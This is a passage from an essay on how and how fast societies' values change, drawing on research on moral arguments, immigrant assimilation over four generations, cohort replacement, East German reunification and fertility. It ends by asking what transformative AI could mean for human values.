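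The method looks better over longer periods. Its typical error in estimating 2018 opinions from 2010 opinions was 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change and 5.3 for extending past trends. This was not a true forecast, because the theory dates from 2015 and the argument ratings are even more recent.

### A cheap taboo that is hard to defend

In the international surveys, acceptance of homosexuality grew faster than any of the other opinions. Moral argument theory predicts that people will stop condemning homosexuality early, because the condemnation is hard to defend by pointing to harm or unfairness. If people instead shed the most demanding commitments first, this one should last about as long as nominal church membership, since it requires most people to give up no time, money or pleasure.

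In one set of surveys, the odds of calling homosexual relations wrong fell by 39% per decade, while the odds of calling premarital sex wrong fell by 18%. If the most burdensome taboos weakened first, the one on premarital sex should have weakened faster, because it restricts far more people. The two taboos' argument advantages correctly predict which one weakened faster.

Other demanding norms have gained support. People became less accepting of adultery and more likely to say that parents should put their children first, even if their own lives are worse for it. Moral argument theory does not explain these changes well, because the arguments on both issues are fairly evenly balanced, but the changes are even harder to reconcile with the idea that people give up demanding norms.

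How much a commitment demands of people is hard to pin down, however. Condemnation of homosexuality demands little of most people, but it is ruinous for gay people and becomes painful for parents whose child comes out. It also becomes harder for everyone to maintain once friends and employers disapprove of it. A defender of the cost rule could say that these burdens drove the change, but would then have to measure them before opinion changed.

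How demanding religious practices are seems to better explain which ones people give up first, while moral arguments seem to better explain changes in how people judge others' behaviour. The theory of moral arguments does little to explain why Danes stopped attending church before they stopped calling themselves Lutherans, since hardly anyone claims that a Sunday service harms or cheats people. A person can also continue to identify with a church long after rejecting its teaching on sex.

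Moral argument theory has trouble explaining why sexual freedom gained support later than the other emancipative values. It treats argument advantages as fixed, so acceptance of homosexuality, which has the largest advantage, should have been among the first changes. The decline of religion could explain the delay. If people who leave religion stop responding to appeals to purity and divine authority, *q* rises, and opinions with an argument advantage spread faster. That would fit Alexander and colleagues' finding that secularity predicted later support for sexual freedom, although Strimling and colleagues assume that a society's share of moral liberals changes little over a few decades.

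## What immigrants and their descendants keep

When a country modernizes, its schools, incomes, religion and media all change together, so it is hard to tell why some values weaken before others. Adults who migrate change their surroundings but not their upbringing. A family that moved from a Sicilian village to New York in 1910 had new neighbours, laws and employers within weeks. If the grandchildren still think differently from other New Yorkers, the local economy can't easily explain the difference, because they all live in the same economy.

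In a column about their research, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli call this the "epidemiological" approach, because epidemiologists also try to separate inherited causes from environmental ones. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli applied it in 2009 to American-born women whose parents had immigrated. These women worked more if women in their parents' country had worked more, and had more children if birth rates there had been higher. Education and the husband's characteristics did not account for the link, which was stronger where people of the same origin lived close together.

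### The flaws of migration as a test

Emigrants differ from the people who stay. A young man who leaves his village may already care less about his father's authority than his brothers do, and immigrants who feel out of place may go home. In a March 2016 draft, Giavazzi and colleagues therefore warn that their results for Irish immigrants do not extend to the Irish who never left.

Descendants also choose which ancestry to report. The General Social Survey asks which countries people's ancestors came from and, if they name several, which one they feel closest to. Half name a single country, and about a fifth cannot identify a main one. A woman with one Italian great-grandfather may call herself Italian because her family kept Italian ways, while a cousin with the same great-grandfather no longer mentions him. People who still report an ancestry have probably kept more of its culture than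 those who don't, which makes inherited values look more durable than they are.

Someone who left Ireland in the 1890s grew up in a very different country from someone who left in the 1950s, so comparing recent immigrants with the great-grandchildren of earlier ones would reflect changes in Ireland as well as in America.

Migration also differs from modernization because migrants enter a society where the majority already holds other values and often rewards people who share them. When a whole society industrializes, its people have no such majority to copy. Migrants' descendants may therefore lose some values faster than people whose neighbours are all changing at the same pace.

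### Why a child might assimilate

Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, set out a model in which a minority child can keep the family's trait or adopt the majority's. A dealing between two people who share a trait is worth V. A child who keeps the family's trait loses a fraction *a* of that value when dealing with the majority. A child who gives it up loses a smaller fraction *b* when dealing with the minority. Giving it up also has a cost *e*, which is higher if the parents have worked hard to pass the trait on, and a personal cost *z*, which varies from child to child. If a share *q* of the people the child meets belong to the minority, the child assimilates when

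(1 − q)Va − qVb − e − z ≥ 0.

Suppose *V* = 1, *q* = 0.1, *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.1, and *z* is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Then 40% of the children assimilate. If the trait matters little in dealings with either group, so that *a* is only 0.1 and *b* only 0.05, none of them do. If segregation means that 40% of the people the children meet belong to the minority, the share who assimilate falls from 40% to 10%.

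Parents in the model want their children to keep the trait, but they also care about their children's well-being. They know that a strict upbringing makes assimilation more painful for a child who does assimilate, so they make less effort to pass the trait on when the gains from assimilating are large. They make more effort when the minority is larger, because the child will deal less with outsiders. Bisin and Verdier assume the opposite, that parents in small groups make the most effort. In the long run, either the trait slowly disappears, or the group is large enough that nobody gains by leaving and its share of the population stays the same.

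Giavazzi and colleagues expect the largest gains to come from changing attitudes to cooperation, since a person who trusts nobody misses many useful dealings. They expect smaller gains from changing views of abortion, prayer or politics, and they think parents care more about passing some of these on. This reasoning is close to the adaptation account, except that parents can resist the change. But Giavazzi and colleagues base their ranking of the gains on plausibility, not measurement.

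### Seven groups over four generations

Giavazzi and colleagues used 21 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1978 to 2014 to track 24 attitudes among Americans of British, German, Irish, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican origin. The first generation consists of immigrants, the second of their American-born children, the third of the immigrants' grandchildren, and the fourth group of all later generations.

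To avoid mixing arrival cohorts, Giavazzi and colleagues built a "synthetic dynasty" from people born about 25 years apart. Its second generation was born in 1917–41, its third in 1942–66 and its fourth from 1967 onwards. The first generation was meant to be immigrants born in 1892–1916, but the survey had reached too few of them, so the researchers added immigrants born in 1917–41. These later-born immigrants make up 204 of the 293 first-generation respondents to the trust question, so most of the "parents" in the dynasty were born in the same period as the "children".

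For each attitude, they estimated how far each group stood from an American norm, after controlling for income, education, religion and other characteristics. The norm is the average for fourth-generation members of the six European groups, about 40% of whom are of British descent. It excludes Americans of African or Asian descent. The distances are in the units of a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no answers. When opinion is evenly divided, a distance of 0.1 is about four percentage points.

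A group counts as having converged if its distance from the norm is no more than half its ancestors'. For example, the Irish group's distance on churchgoing fell from 0.76 in the first generation to 0.14 in the fourth. The table gives the average share of the seven groups that had converged.

| Attitudes to | By the second generation | By the fourth generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation (trust, fairness, helpfulness) | 33% | 81% |
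| Family and children | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Religion | 46% | 60% |
| Abortion | 50% | 57% |
| Hard work or luck as the way to get ahead | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual behaviour | 43% | 43% |
| Government and politics | 43% | 38% |

Views of cooperation changed slowly at first and then converged more than any others. By the second generation only one of the seven groups had halved its distance on trust, and by the fourth, five had. If sharing these attitudes brings such large gains, it is odd that the immigrants' grandchildren and great-grandchildren received most of them. Giavazzi and colleagues suggest that immigrants needed time to discover the gains, or that they at first lived among their own people and had less need to trust outsiders.

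Some attitudes in the same category differ greatly in how many groups converged on them. All seven groups converged on whether divorce should be easier, but only three did on whether old people should live with their grown-up children. Five converged on whether a working mother can have a warm relationship with her children, and four on whether women are suited to politics. Giavazzi and colleagues explain the difference between these last two by the wages a family gains when women work. They admit that the convergence of five groups on belief in an afterlife is puzzling. The convergence on divorce is also hard to explain, since few people lose a job or a customer over their views on it.

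Groups also differed in how much they changed overall. People of German descent converged on 79% of the attitudes, the Irish and British on 67%, Italians and Mexicans on 58%, Scandinavians on 54% and Poles on 38%. Convergence tended to be lower for groups from countries with strong family ties (rank correlation −0.62) and groups living in more segregated neighbourhoods (−0.56), and higher for groups whose immigrants knew more English words (0.43). With only seven groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so any of these links could be a coincidence.

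### How firm is the ranking?

Giavazzi and colleagues reversed their ranking of sexual attitudes between drafts. Their first draft (2014) listed views of premarital sex among the attitudes that converged quickly, though their column placed views of homosexuality among the slow ones. The March 2016 draft still had "sexual matters" converging "rather quickly", but the August 2016 revision and the published article ranked them among the slowest.

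They don't explain the change, but their method had also changed. The March draft left the British out of the count, because they largely define the norm, and divided the birth cohorts at slightly different years. Leaving the British out of the 2019 figures would raise the result for sexual behaviour only from 43% to 50%, so the new cohorts or other revisions probably mattered more. The result also depends on the control variables. In a 2017 draft, Giavazzi and colleagues report that convergence on sexual behaviour rises from 43% to 71% without controls for income, education and family circumstances. Descendants' views of sex apparently changed as their schooling became more like everyone else's.

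The March 2016 draft used premarital sex to illustrate the gains from assimilation, since where couples usually live together before marrying, someone who refuses will find it harder to marry. The 2019 article instead lists sexuality among the attitudes where assimilation brings little gain. Both arguments are reasonable, so the model alone could not predict how readily attitudes toward sex would change.

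The published distances suggest another reason for the low ranking: some groups may have failed to converge because they started close to the norm. On premarital sex, the four groups that failed to converge had all started within 0.2 of the norm, while the three that started further away, the Scandinavians, Mexicans and Germans, all converged. The pattern is similar for political outlook. Immigrants from Germany stood 0.002 from the norm and their descendants 0.098, so they count as a failure although both distances are small. Mexicans, the only group with a big initial gap, cut it by three-quarters. Giavazzi and colleagues checked whether groups close to the norm distorted the results, but they reclassified only the closest tenth.

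Comparing the spread of views across groups avoids this problem. In the 2017 draft, the standard deviation across groups fell between the first and fourth generations by 72% for views on homosexuality and 68% for premarital sex, almost as much as for trust (73%). It fell by only 45% for churchgoing and 29% for abortion on any grounds. On this evidence, views on abortion and religion are slow to converge, but views on sexual behaviour probably aren't.

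An immigrant group can count as not having converged on the norm even if its descendants have lost the value they inherited. Polish immigrants went to church more than the norm, but their fourth-generation descendants went less than the norm, by a slightly larger margin. Italian immigrants were less accepting of homosexuality than the norm, while their descendants were more accepting than the norm.

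Small samples add to the uncertainty. Only 22 Scandinavian and 19 Irish immigrants answered the question about trust. Averages based on so few people can fall far from the norm by luck, and the larger samples of later generations will then seem to converge. Suppose that every group had in fact matched the norm in every generation. The chance that a group would still appear to have halved its distance is

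(2/π) × arctan(r/2),

where *r* is the sampling error in the first generation divided by the sampling error in the later one. With the samples for the trust question, this averages about 40% by the second generation and 54% by the fourth. The real results, averaged over all 24 attitudes, were 43% and 60%. Only cooperation, at 81%, is far above what chance would produce.

Even so, much of the convergence was real. In samples of this size, chance alone would give the seven groups' averages a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 in the first generation and 0.1 in the fourth, whereas the typical observed values were 0.40 and 0.14. The immigrant groups evidently did differ, and most of the differences had disappeared after four generations, though the order in which they disappeared is much less certain.

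### How long ancestry remains visible

In an apparent contradiction of the finding that trust converges, Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc reported in 2010 that the trust of Americans with immigrant ancestors still followed the level of trust in the ancestral country, even in the fourth generation. Giavazzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched each generation with people of similar age in the country of origin. The figures below show how strongly attitudes in the country of origin predicted those of the descendants, with zero meaning no link.

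| Attitude | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Prayer | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Churchgoing | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Children's independence | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Children's obedience | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| Working mothers | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Homosexuality | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

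Trust is still the attitude most closely linked to the country of origin, although it is also among those that converged most. Both can be true because groups can become more alike and still rank in the same order. Fourth-generation Italians and Mexicans remained less trusting than the norm, as their ancestors had been. In prayer and churchgoing, by contrast, groups still differ somewhat, but no longer in the way their countries of origin do. Some of those differences probably arose in America or reflect small samples.

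The table also shows why studies that stop at the second generation can mislead. The children of immigrants had kept almost all of the original link on trust, but on obedience it was nearly gone. A researcher who studied only one of these values could conclude either that culture hardly changes or that it vanishes almost at once.

Most European research can follow only immigrants and their children, because large-scale immigration from outside the continent is fairly recent. Peter Dinesen and Marc Hooghe found in 2010 that immigrants in Western Europe adapt to the level of trust among the native population, and that their children do so more strongly. In 2019 Niclas Berggren, Martin Ljunge and Therese Nilsson examined tolerance of gay people among immigrants' children in Europe. Of 46 characteristics of the parents' home countries, the share of Muslims was the most reliable predictor. Children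 whose parents came from countries with a larger share tended to be less tolerant.

Upbringing and surroundings both matter in the European results, as in the American ones, but trust seems to have adapted sooner in Europe. However, the studies measure different things. Dinesen and Hooghe compared immigrants across host countries, so they could see whether the same kind of migrant becomes more trusting in Denmark than in Portugal, while Giavazzi and colleagues studied only one host country. It is also too early to know whether the gap in tolerance will last, because most of the great-grandchildren who could settle the question are not yet adults.

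### Family duties and favourite foods

Broad survey categories can hide changes within a single value. In 1987 the psychologist Fabio Sabogal and co-authors published a study of familism, a strong attachment to the family and identification with it, among 452 Hispanic and 227 non-Hispanic white people in the United States. They divided familism into the duty to support relatives, the confidence that relatives will help in turn, and the use of relatives as a guide to behavior.

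More acculturated Hispanic respondents felt less obligated to their relatives and were less guided by them, but they were no less confident of their family's support. Even the most acculturated were more attached to their families than the non-Hispanic white respondents were. Respondents of Mexican, Cuban and Central American origin gave similar answers.

This resembles the division Kağıtçıbaşı predicted, in which closeness outlasts control. Giavazzi and colleagues' figures also support this prediction, since Mexican Americans' distance from the norm on children's obedience fell from 0.49 to 0.04 over four generations. But confidence that one's relatives will help is partly a factual belief, and it may have lasted because relatives kept helping, whatever people thought they owed one another. Sabogal and colleagues also compared different people at one time, and people already less devoted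 to their families may have found it easier to acculturate.

Migrants can keep their taste for familiar food, even though it seems a much less important part of a culture than duty to parents. Under the core tradition hypothesis, it would be among the traits that people readily exchange. In a 2016 paper, the economist David Atkin found that households that had moved from one Indian state to another got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours did, because they kept buying the foods of their home state. A family from a rice-growing region, for example, might keep eating rice where wheat was cheaper. The households that lost the most calories this way would have consumed 7% more if they had shared their neighbours' tastes.

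That is a large loss in a country where many people were undernourished. Under the model, people should have switched foods for a gain this large, unless giving up the food was itself a great loss to them. The adaptation account also struggles to explain the habit, since it was plainly expensive. Early learning explains it better. Children get used to certain foods at home, and a family can keep cooking them without its neighbours' cooperation, whereas someone who distrusts strangers faces the consequences at work and in the market. However, Atkin's migrants had mostly grown up elsewhere, so their preference for rice or wheat may not last among grandchildren who eat at school with everyone else.

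## How fast can a society's values change?

Immigrant families in the United States took three or four generations to come close to the American norm on trust, but American opposition to same-sex marriage fell by 33 points between 2004 and 2018. When values change only because younger generations replace older ones, a society's average view can shift no faster than older people die, whereas adults could in principle all change their minds within a year. How long a value outlasts the conditions that favoured it therefore depends largely on whether adults revise it.

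### Age, period and cohort

A survey may find that people of 70 are less tolerant than people of 30 without showing why. *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) sets out the usual explanations. An age effect comes from growing older, as when people lose interest in radical politics once they have some wealth to protect. A period effect comes from an event, such as a war, that affects people of every age. A cohort effect is the lasting influence of the conditions in which people grew up.

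Researchers cannot fully separate these effects, even with a bigger sample, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. Suppose that support for a norm is half a point higher for each later year of birth and never changes within a cohort. A pure cohort effect would produce this pattern, but the figures would be identical if people lost half a point of support with every birthday while events raised everyone's support by half a point a year.

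If ageing and events produced the figures, average support would stop rising as soon as events stopped pushing it up, but if upbringing produced them, it would keep rising for decades as the oldest and least favourable cohorts died. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers usually make an assumption, for instance about how opinions change with age. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey call all such solutions somewhat arbitrary and settle for separating differences between cohorts from changes within them.

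### The speed limit of replacement

In the simple population used earlier, with adults spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, new adults replace one in 60 each year. When *e* is the percentage of new adults who support a norm and *l* is the percentage among those who die, average support changes each year by

(e − l) / 60.

If adulthood lasts 60 years and new adults are 30 points more favourable than the people they replace, the average moves by half a point a year, so a change of 20 points takes 40 years. Longer lives slow this down. With 70 years of adulthood, the same change takes about 47 years.

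Replacement of people who die by new adults can move a society's average by at most about 1.7 points a year, even if the gap between the two groups is the full 100 points. American opposition to same-sex marriage fell by 2.4 points a year, or 33 points in fourteen years. Even if everyone who died had opposed it and every new adult had accepted it, replacement would have lowered opposition by only 23 points in that time. With a more realistic gap of 30 points, replacement would have lowered it by seven. Adults who changed their minds must have accounted for the rest of the fall.

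### Interviewing the same people three times

Between 2006 and 2014, the General Social Survey interviewed several groups of Americans three times each, at two-year intervals. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these interviews to find out how often adults have a lasting change of mind. They needed the third interview because people often change their answers for trivial reasons, such as misreading the question. Someone who says yes and then no will probably say no the third time if the change of mind was real, but is as likely to say yes as no if they were only wavering around a settled view.

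Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions, using the model

expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

β measures how consistently people answer, and φ measures how much better their second answer predicts a later one than their first does. If views are settled, both answers predict it equally well and φ is 0.5. If adults make lasting changes, the second answer predicts it better and φ is closer to 1. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change.

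Interviewers asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about half of them, or 129, would have repeated their second answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as lasting changes, which is less than 1% of the sample. The real number may be about twice as high, because 37 people with lasting changes plus half of the other 220 also make 147.

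By their count, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. But if even 1% of adults change their minds every two years, all in the same direction, the average moves by half a point a year. That is as fast as generational replacement moves it when the generations are 30 points apart. Usually, though, some of the changes cancel out.

The method may also miss some real change. If everyone's views shift by the same amount, α absorbs the shift, and random errors in people's answers pull φ towards 0.5. Four years is also a short time to observe a change of mind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and found that adults can still change, though Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey note that these changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people.

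On most questions where age mattered, younger adults changed more. Americans over 30 showed no sign of lasting change in how much they trusted other people, which may help explain why immigrant families needed generations to converge on trust. But older people were more likely than younger ones to change their minds about whether elderly parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think seriously about some questions until later in life.

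### Topics that are hard to discuss

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey expected adults to revise their views less often on sensitive topics than on others. Such views may be central to how people see the world. People also rarely discuss them, so they may not notice that their neighbours have started to think differently.

To test this, they used 56 World Values Survey questions from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, covering 1981 to 2020. They also asked 802 people how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest topics in most of the countries. For each question they then calculated

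τ = variation explained by birth cohort alone / variation explained by birth cohort and trends within cohorts.

A τ close to 1 means that birth year is almost enough to predict how opinion differs, as it would be if opinion changed only through generational replacement. More sensitive questions tended to have a higher τ, by about 0.15 per standard deviation of sensitivity. Opinion on them changed about as much overall as on other questions, and on most questions of either kind it changed little in forty years. The questions on which opinion changed mainly within cohorts were mostly about confidence in institutions and how to raise children.

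This supports the idea that adults revise some kinds of values more readily than others, but τ probably overstates the role of replacement. The youngest cohorts appear only in recent surveys. If people of all ages have lately become more tolerant, a model that includes only birth years will attribute some of that tolerance to the young cohorts' upbringing. The sensitivity ratings are also recent, and a topic that people discuss easily today may have been almost unmentionable in 1981.

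Acceptance of homosexuality changed more consistently than anything else in the eight countries. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey attribute most of this change to differences between cohorts, but in Sweden change within cohorts mattered about as much. In the United States, τ was only 0.67. It was 0.72 in their artificial example where every cohort changed its views over time, so the American figure is compatible with adults changing their views a great deal.

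Kiley and Vaisey's interviews support this. Adults' answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, but their answers about legalizing marijuana showed little, although public opinion on it had also shifted considerably. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the difference to the intense public attention to gay rights and to leading politicians, including Barack Obama, publicly supporting same-sex marriage. People can pay attention to only a few issues at once, so only a few values are likely to change this quickly at the same time. If so, some values may be shed early because campaigners and politicians drew attention to them, even if other values fit modern life just as badly.

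### East Germans after 1990

Germany's reunification shows how adults respond when their whole society changes abruptly. The Allies divided the country in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans in either part believed, and in 1990 the East adopted West Germany's political and economic system almost at once. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey to compare people from East and West in 1997 and 2002. Respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care.

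In 1997, people from the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar people from the West to give this responsibility wholly or mostly to the state. The gap was widest among people who had spent the longest under communism. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, depending on the question, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier.

By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this rate it would close between 20 and 40 years after reunification. They estimated that about a third of the narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones and two-thirds from people changing their minds.

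Communism may not explain the whole gap. About a quarter of it seems to reflect the East's relative poverty, since people there gained more from public spending. About three million people had left for the West before the Berlin Wall was built in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more in favor of state support from the start. But this migration would not explain why individual East Germans later moved closer to Western views.

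The forecast turned out to be too optimistic for most of the questions. When the survey repeated them in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. Even there, it had hardly changed among people who answered in all three years, so almost all of the narrowing came from replacement. West Germans had meanwhile become more favourable to the state on all five questions, so some of the difference had disappeared because they had moved towards the Eastern view.

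East German adults seem to have adjusted fairly quickly at first and then largely stopped. Inglehart described the reverse for sexual norms, which changed slowly at first and then fast. Many East Germans may have changed their minds early because they could see for themselves how pensions and unemployment insurance worked in the new system. Everyday experience is less likely to settle whether suicide is ever justifiable.

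### When opportunities outran expectations

In much of southern Europe and East Asia, the economy changed within a generation but habits at home did not. Goldin (2024), in *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, argues that this helps explain the very low birth rates there. She compares Greece, Italy, Japan, Portugal, South Korea and Spain, which grew abruptly after the 1950s, with Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, which grew more steadily. The countries that grew abruptly generally had higher birth rates in the 1970s, but by the late 1990s their rates had fallen to about 1.3 children per woman, well below the rates in the other countries.

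In Goldin's model, people's wishes depend partly on the traditions they inherited and partly on the economy they meet at the age of 20. Men give more weight to tradition because they benefit more from it. If income has grown by a factor *g* between the parents' generation and the children's,

children men want / children women want = g^(δ(αₘ − α_f)),

where αₘ and α_f are the weights that men and women give to tradition, and δ is how strongly higher income reduces the number of children people want. Suppose that δ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. If income grows by half, men want 6% more children than women do. If it grows 4.5-fold, as it did in South Korea between 1980 and 2005, they want 25% more. In the model, the less housework men do, the closer the couple's decision is to what the woman wants.

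A South Korean woman born in 1980 usually had parents who had grown up poor, often in the countryside. Between 1995 and 2005, the share of women aged 25 to 34 with some higher education rose from 24% to 51%. But many of the men these women might marry had grown up expecting a wife to run the home. By 2022 the country's fertility rate was 0.78 children per woman, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

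Japanese women do 3.1 hours more unpaid work at home each day than Japanese men, while the gap in Sweden is 0.8 hours. Asia News Network's *Nobel economist links South Korea’s birth rate crisis to women’s housework burden* gives the South Korean gap as 2.8 hours. Across Goldin's twelve countries, each extra hour goes with about 0.19 fewer children per woman. That pattern would give South Korea about 1.35 children per woman in 2019, but the actual figure was below 1, so something besides housework must also be keeping births down. Goldin cites other research that attributes the low birth rate to the high cost of getting a child into a good university.

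The link between housework and births may also be weaker than it looks. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Are We Really in a 'New Era' of the Economic Analysis*, the demographer Lyman Stone rechecked a similar result from an earlier review by other economists. When he added countries and used a broader measure of housework, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.37. The institute campaigns for marriage and larger families, but the calculation is a reasonable check. Goldin's result, which uses different data, held up fairly well when she extended it to 20 countries.

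It is harder to show that the speed of growth was responsible. The six countries that grew abruptly are also mostly Catholic or Orthodox, or have a Confucian heritage, so their family traditions might have been unusually strong even if growth had been slow. Goldin accepts that these traditions probably strengthened men's attachment to the past.

### Does speed change which values go?

Suppose that conditions change steadily until a new norm suits everyone, and that people adopt whichever norm suits conditions the year they turn 18 and never reconsider. The table shows how far the population's norms lag behind conditions, which Nunn calls mismatch.

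| Time conditions take to change | Widest gap between norms and conditions | Time until the gap closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 years | 25 points | 180 years |
| 60 years | 50 points | 120 years |
| 30 years | 75 points | 90 years |

The old norm disappears in every case, and the total gap over the years is the same, but faster change makes the conflict shorter and much more intense. If adults can revise some values and not others, speed also affects the order in which values change. During a slow transition, generational replacement can change values almost as quickly as adults change their minds. During a fast transition, people may change how they raise children or what they expect of the state decades before they change their views on abortion or euthanasia.

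But change can be selective without being fast. Fernández (2025), in *Understanding Cultural Change*, describes research by the economist Edoardo Teso on the Atlantic slave trade, which lasted four centuries. Traders took about two men for every woman, and women in the affected societies took over work that had been reserved for men. In the ethnic groups that lost the most people, women are still more likely to have jobs. But views on wife-beating and on women's right to political office did not change in the same way. Fernández concludes that researchers still need to explain why some norms change while others in the same area of life don't, and what makes cultural change fast or slow.

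An intense conflict might also damage a value that neither side rejects. When most men and women disagree about who should do the housework, many will struggle to find a partner who shares their view, even if they all want a family. South Korea's low birth rate is consistent with this, but a birth rate doesn't measure how much people value having children. Comparing regions of one country that urbanized at different speeds would be a better test, because their religious and family traditions would be more alike than those of different countries.

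Low fertility could slow the change in values. At South Korea's rate of 0.78 births per woman, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before. Young people will therefore make up a shrinking share of the country's adults, and average opinion will take longer to reflect their views.

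## What each view predicts if AI transforms the economy

Even South Korea, which grew rich within a lifetime, needed most of its adults to work the whole time. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could end that need. No theory of modernization was designed for this case, but each implies something about it once we add a premise about who gets the income, who feels threatened or who has children.

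### Security or dependence

Inglehart himself extended the security view to AI in the last chapter of *Cultural Evolution*, "The coming of artificial intelligence society". He uses that term for a phase in which computers can replace lawyers, doctors and programmers as well as factory workers. He thinks such a society could abolish poverty and lengthen lives, but he expects markets alone to send almost all the gains to people at the very top. The heads of large American companies earned 20 times as much as their average employee in 1965 and 354 times as much in 2012.

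On the security view, the effect on values depends on how widely the gains from AI are shared. If governments spread them widely enough that people can take survival for granted, each new generation should care less about obedience and more about self-expression. If most people lose secure jobs and get little in return, they should turn to strong leaders, conformity and hostility to outsiders. In *Trump and the Xenophobic Populist Parties*, Inglehart (2017) warned of "an economy that doesn't need a human workforce" and wanted governments to create useful jobs in health, education, research and the arts.

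His evidence that AI had already begun to make people insecure is weak. He notes that the real incomes of American graduates had stagnated since about 1990, but for most of that time computers couldn't do a lawyer's or doctor's work. The figures do show that an economy can grow without making educated people better off.

People might also live comfortably on payments that a government or a company could stop at any time, but they could hardly take survival for granted. Soviet welfare provided this kind of security, and Russians' priorities apparently turned materialist soon after it collapsed. By that reasoning, income from assets people own should encourage self-expression more than an equal income that depends on a ruler's goodwill.

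AI might help settle whether self-expression spreads because of security or because of jobs that require people to use their own judgement, because it could make people more secure while taking those jobs away. If self-expression kept spreading among people who had never had such a job, security would look like the stronger cause.

### What paid work has upheld

Employers reward values such as diligence, punctuality and respect for schooling. A cook who is always late gets fired, for example, but that penalty disappears if machines do the cooking. Under the adaptation account, these values should weaken as AI replaces paid work, if the rewards of that work were what kept them strong.

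Values such as diligence could still take a very long time to fade. In the copying formula used earlier for modern work, a value declines only if it puts the people who hold it at a disadvantage. Suppose that 90% of people value diligence, that it no longer earns them anything, and that the leisure they give up makes them look 10% less successful to others. After three generations, 87% of people would still value it, and after ten generations, 76% would. A faster decline would require adults to change their minds or schools to stop teaching it.

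Equal standing may be more fragile because it depends heavily on how powerful people behave. When factories needed workers and armies needed conscripts, rulers had practical reasons to grant ordinary people votes, schools and pensions. Inglehart expects people's bargaining power to shrink in an AI economy, though he hopes voters will make the state share the wealth. That would require voters to keep their influence over the state even after strikes stopped being effective.

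Kağıtçıbaşı's theory of the family predicts that obedience could regain support in very rich countries if adult children come to depend on their parents again. Parents lost control over whom their children married partly because the children earned their own wages. If jobs disappear and families live on land, savings or shares that the parents own, adult children will lose that independence. This should not happen if the state pays every adult separately. Researchers can already test the prediction by comparing existing benefits that go to households with those that go to individuals.

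### Traditions and threatened markers

Huntington and Eisenstadt would expect each country to adopt AI and fit it to its own traditions. In Nunn's model, AI could shrink the traditionalists' share of the population by making the world change more often and making it easier to find out what works. In the earlier example, doubling the chance of a shock to 20% per generation and halving the effort of checking cut that share from 89% to 25%.

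But AI can't make everything easier to check to the same degree. It might quickly work out which crop suits a field, but not whether a religious or moral rule serves a society. If such rules are as hard to check as before, and with the higher chance of a shock, 75% of people would still copy their elders on them.

On the identity view, people will defend whatever marks their group if they believe AI threatens it and they have someone to blame. German Americans resisted laws against their language, but a small language could decline without resistance if everyone found machine translation convenient. Resistance would be much more likely if a government replaced its minority-language offices with an AI system in the majority language.

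In his lecture, Inglehart complicates his own theory by arguing that losing the familiar norms of childhood also makes people feel insecure, especially if they have little security to begin with. An AI boom could then provoke an authoritarian reaction even while making most people richer, because so much else would be changing.

### Who has the children

The selection view predicts that the values that survive will be those of groups that grow and keep their members. Inglehart notes that although rich countries have secularized, the world has more people with traditional religious views than ever before, because secular people have far fewer children. AI could strengthen this effect by making large families affordable.

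AI might relieve the living costs and career pressures linked to shrinking Haredi families. If Haredi women had 6.5 children each, as they did recently, instead of the projected 4.3, and 13.5% of the children still left the community, about 5.6 children per woman would stay instead of 3.7. The share leaving would have to rise to 43% to cancel that gain.

But large families might matter less if machines run the factories and fight the wars. A small group that owned many machines could then outcompete a populous one. Selection would favour values that help a group acquire and control machines, and those values might have nothing to do with marriage or children.

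### Morris and the energy theory of values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris applies a version of the selection view to all of human history. He argues that how a society gets its energy determines which values will help it survive. The table further simplifies the philosopher John Danaher's summary of this pattern in *Axiological Futurism*.

| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
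| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality of wealth | Mostly reject it | Accept it | Accept some |
| Inequality between the sexes | Accept some | Accept it | Mostly reject it |
| Violence | Accept some | Accept less | Mostly reject it |

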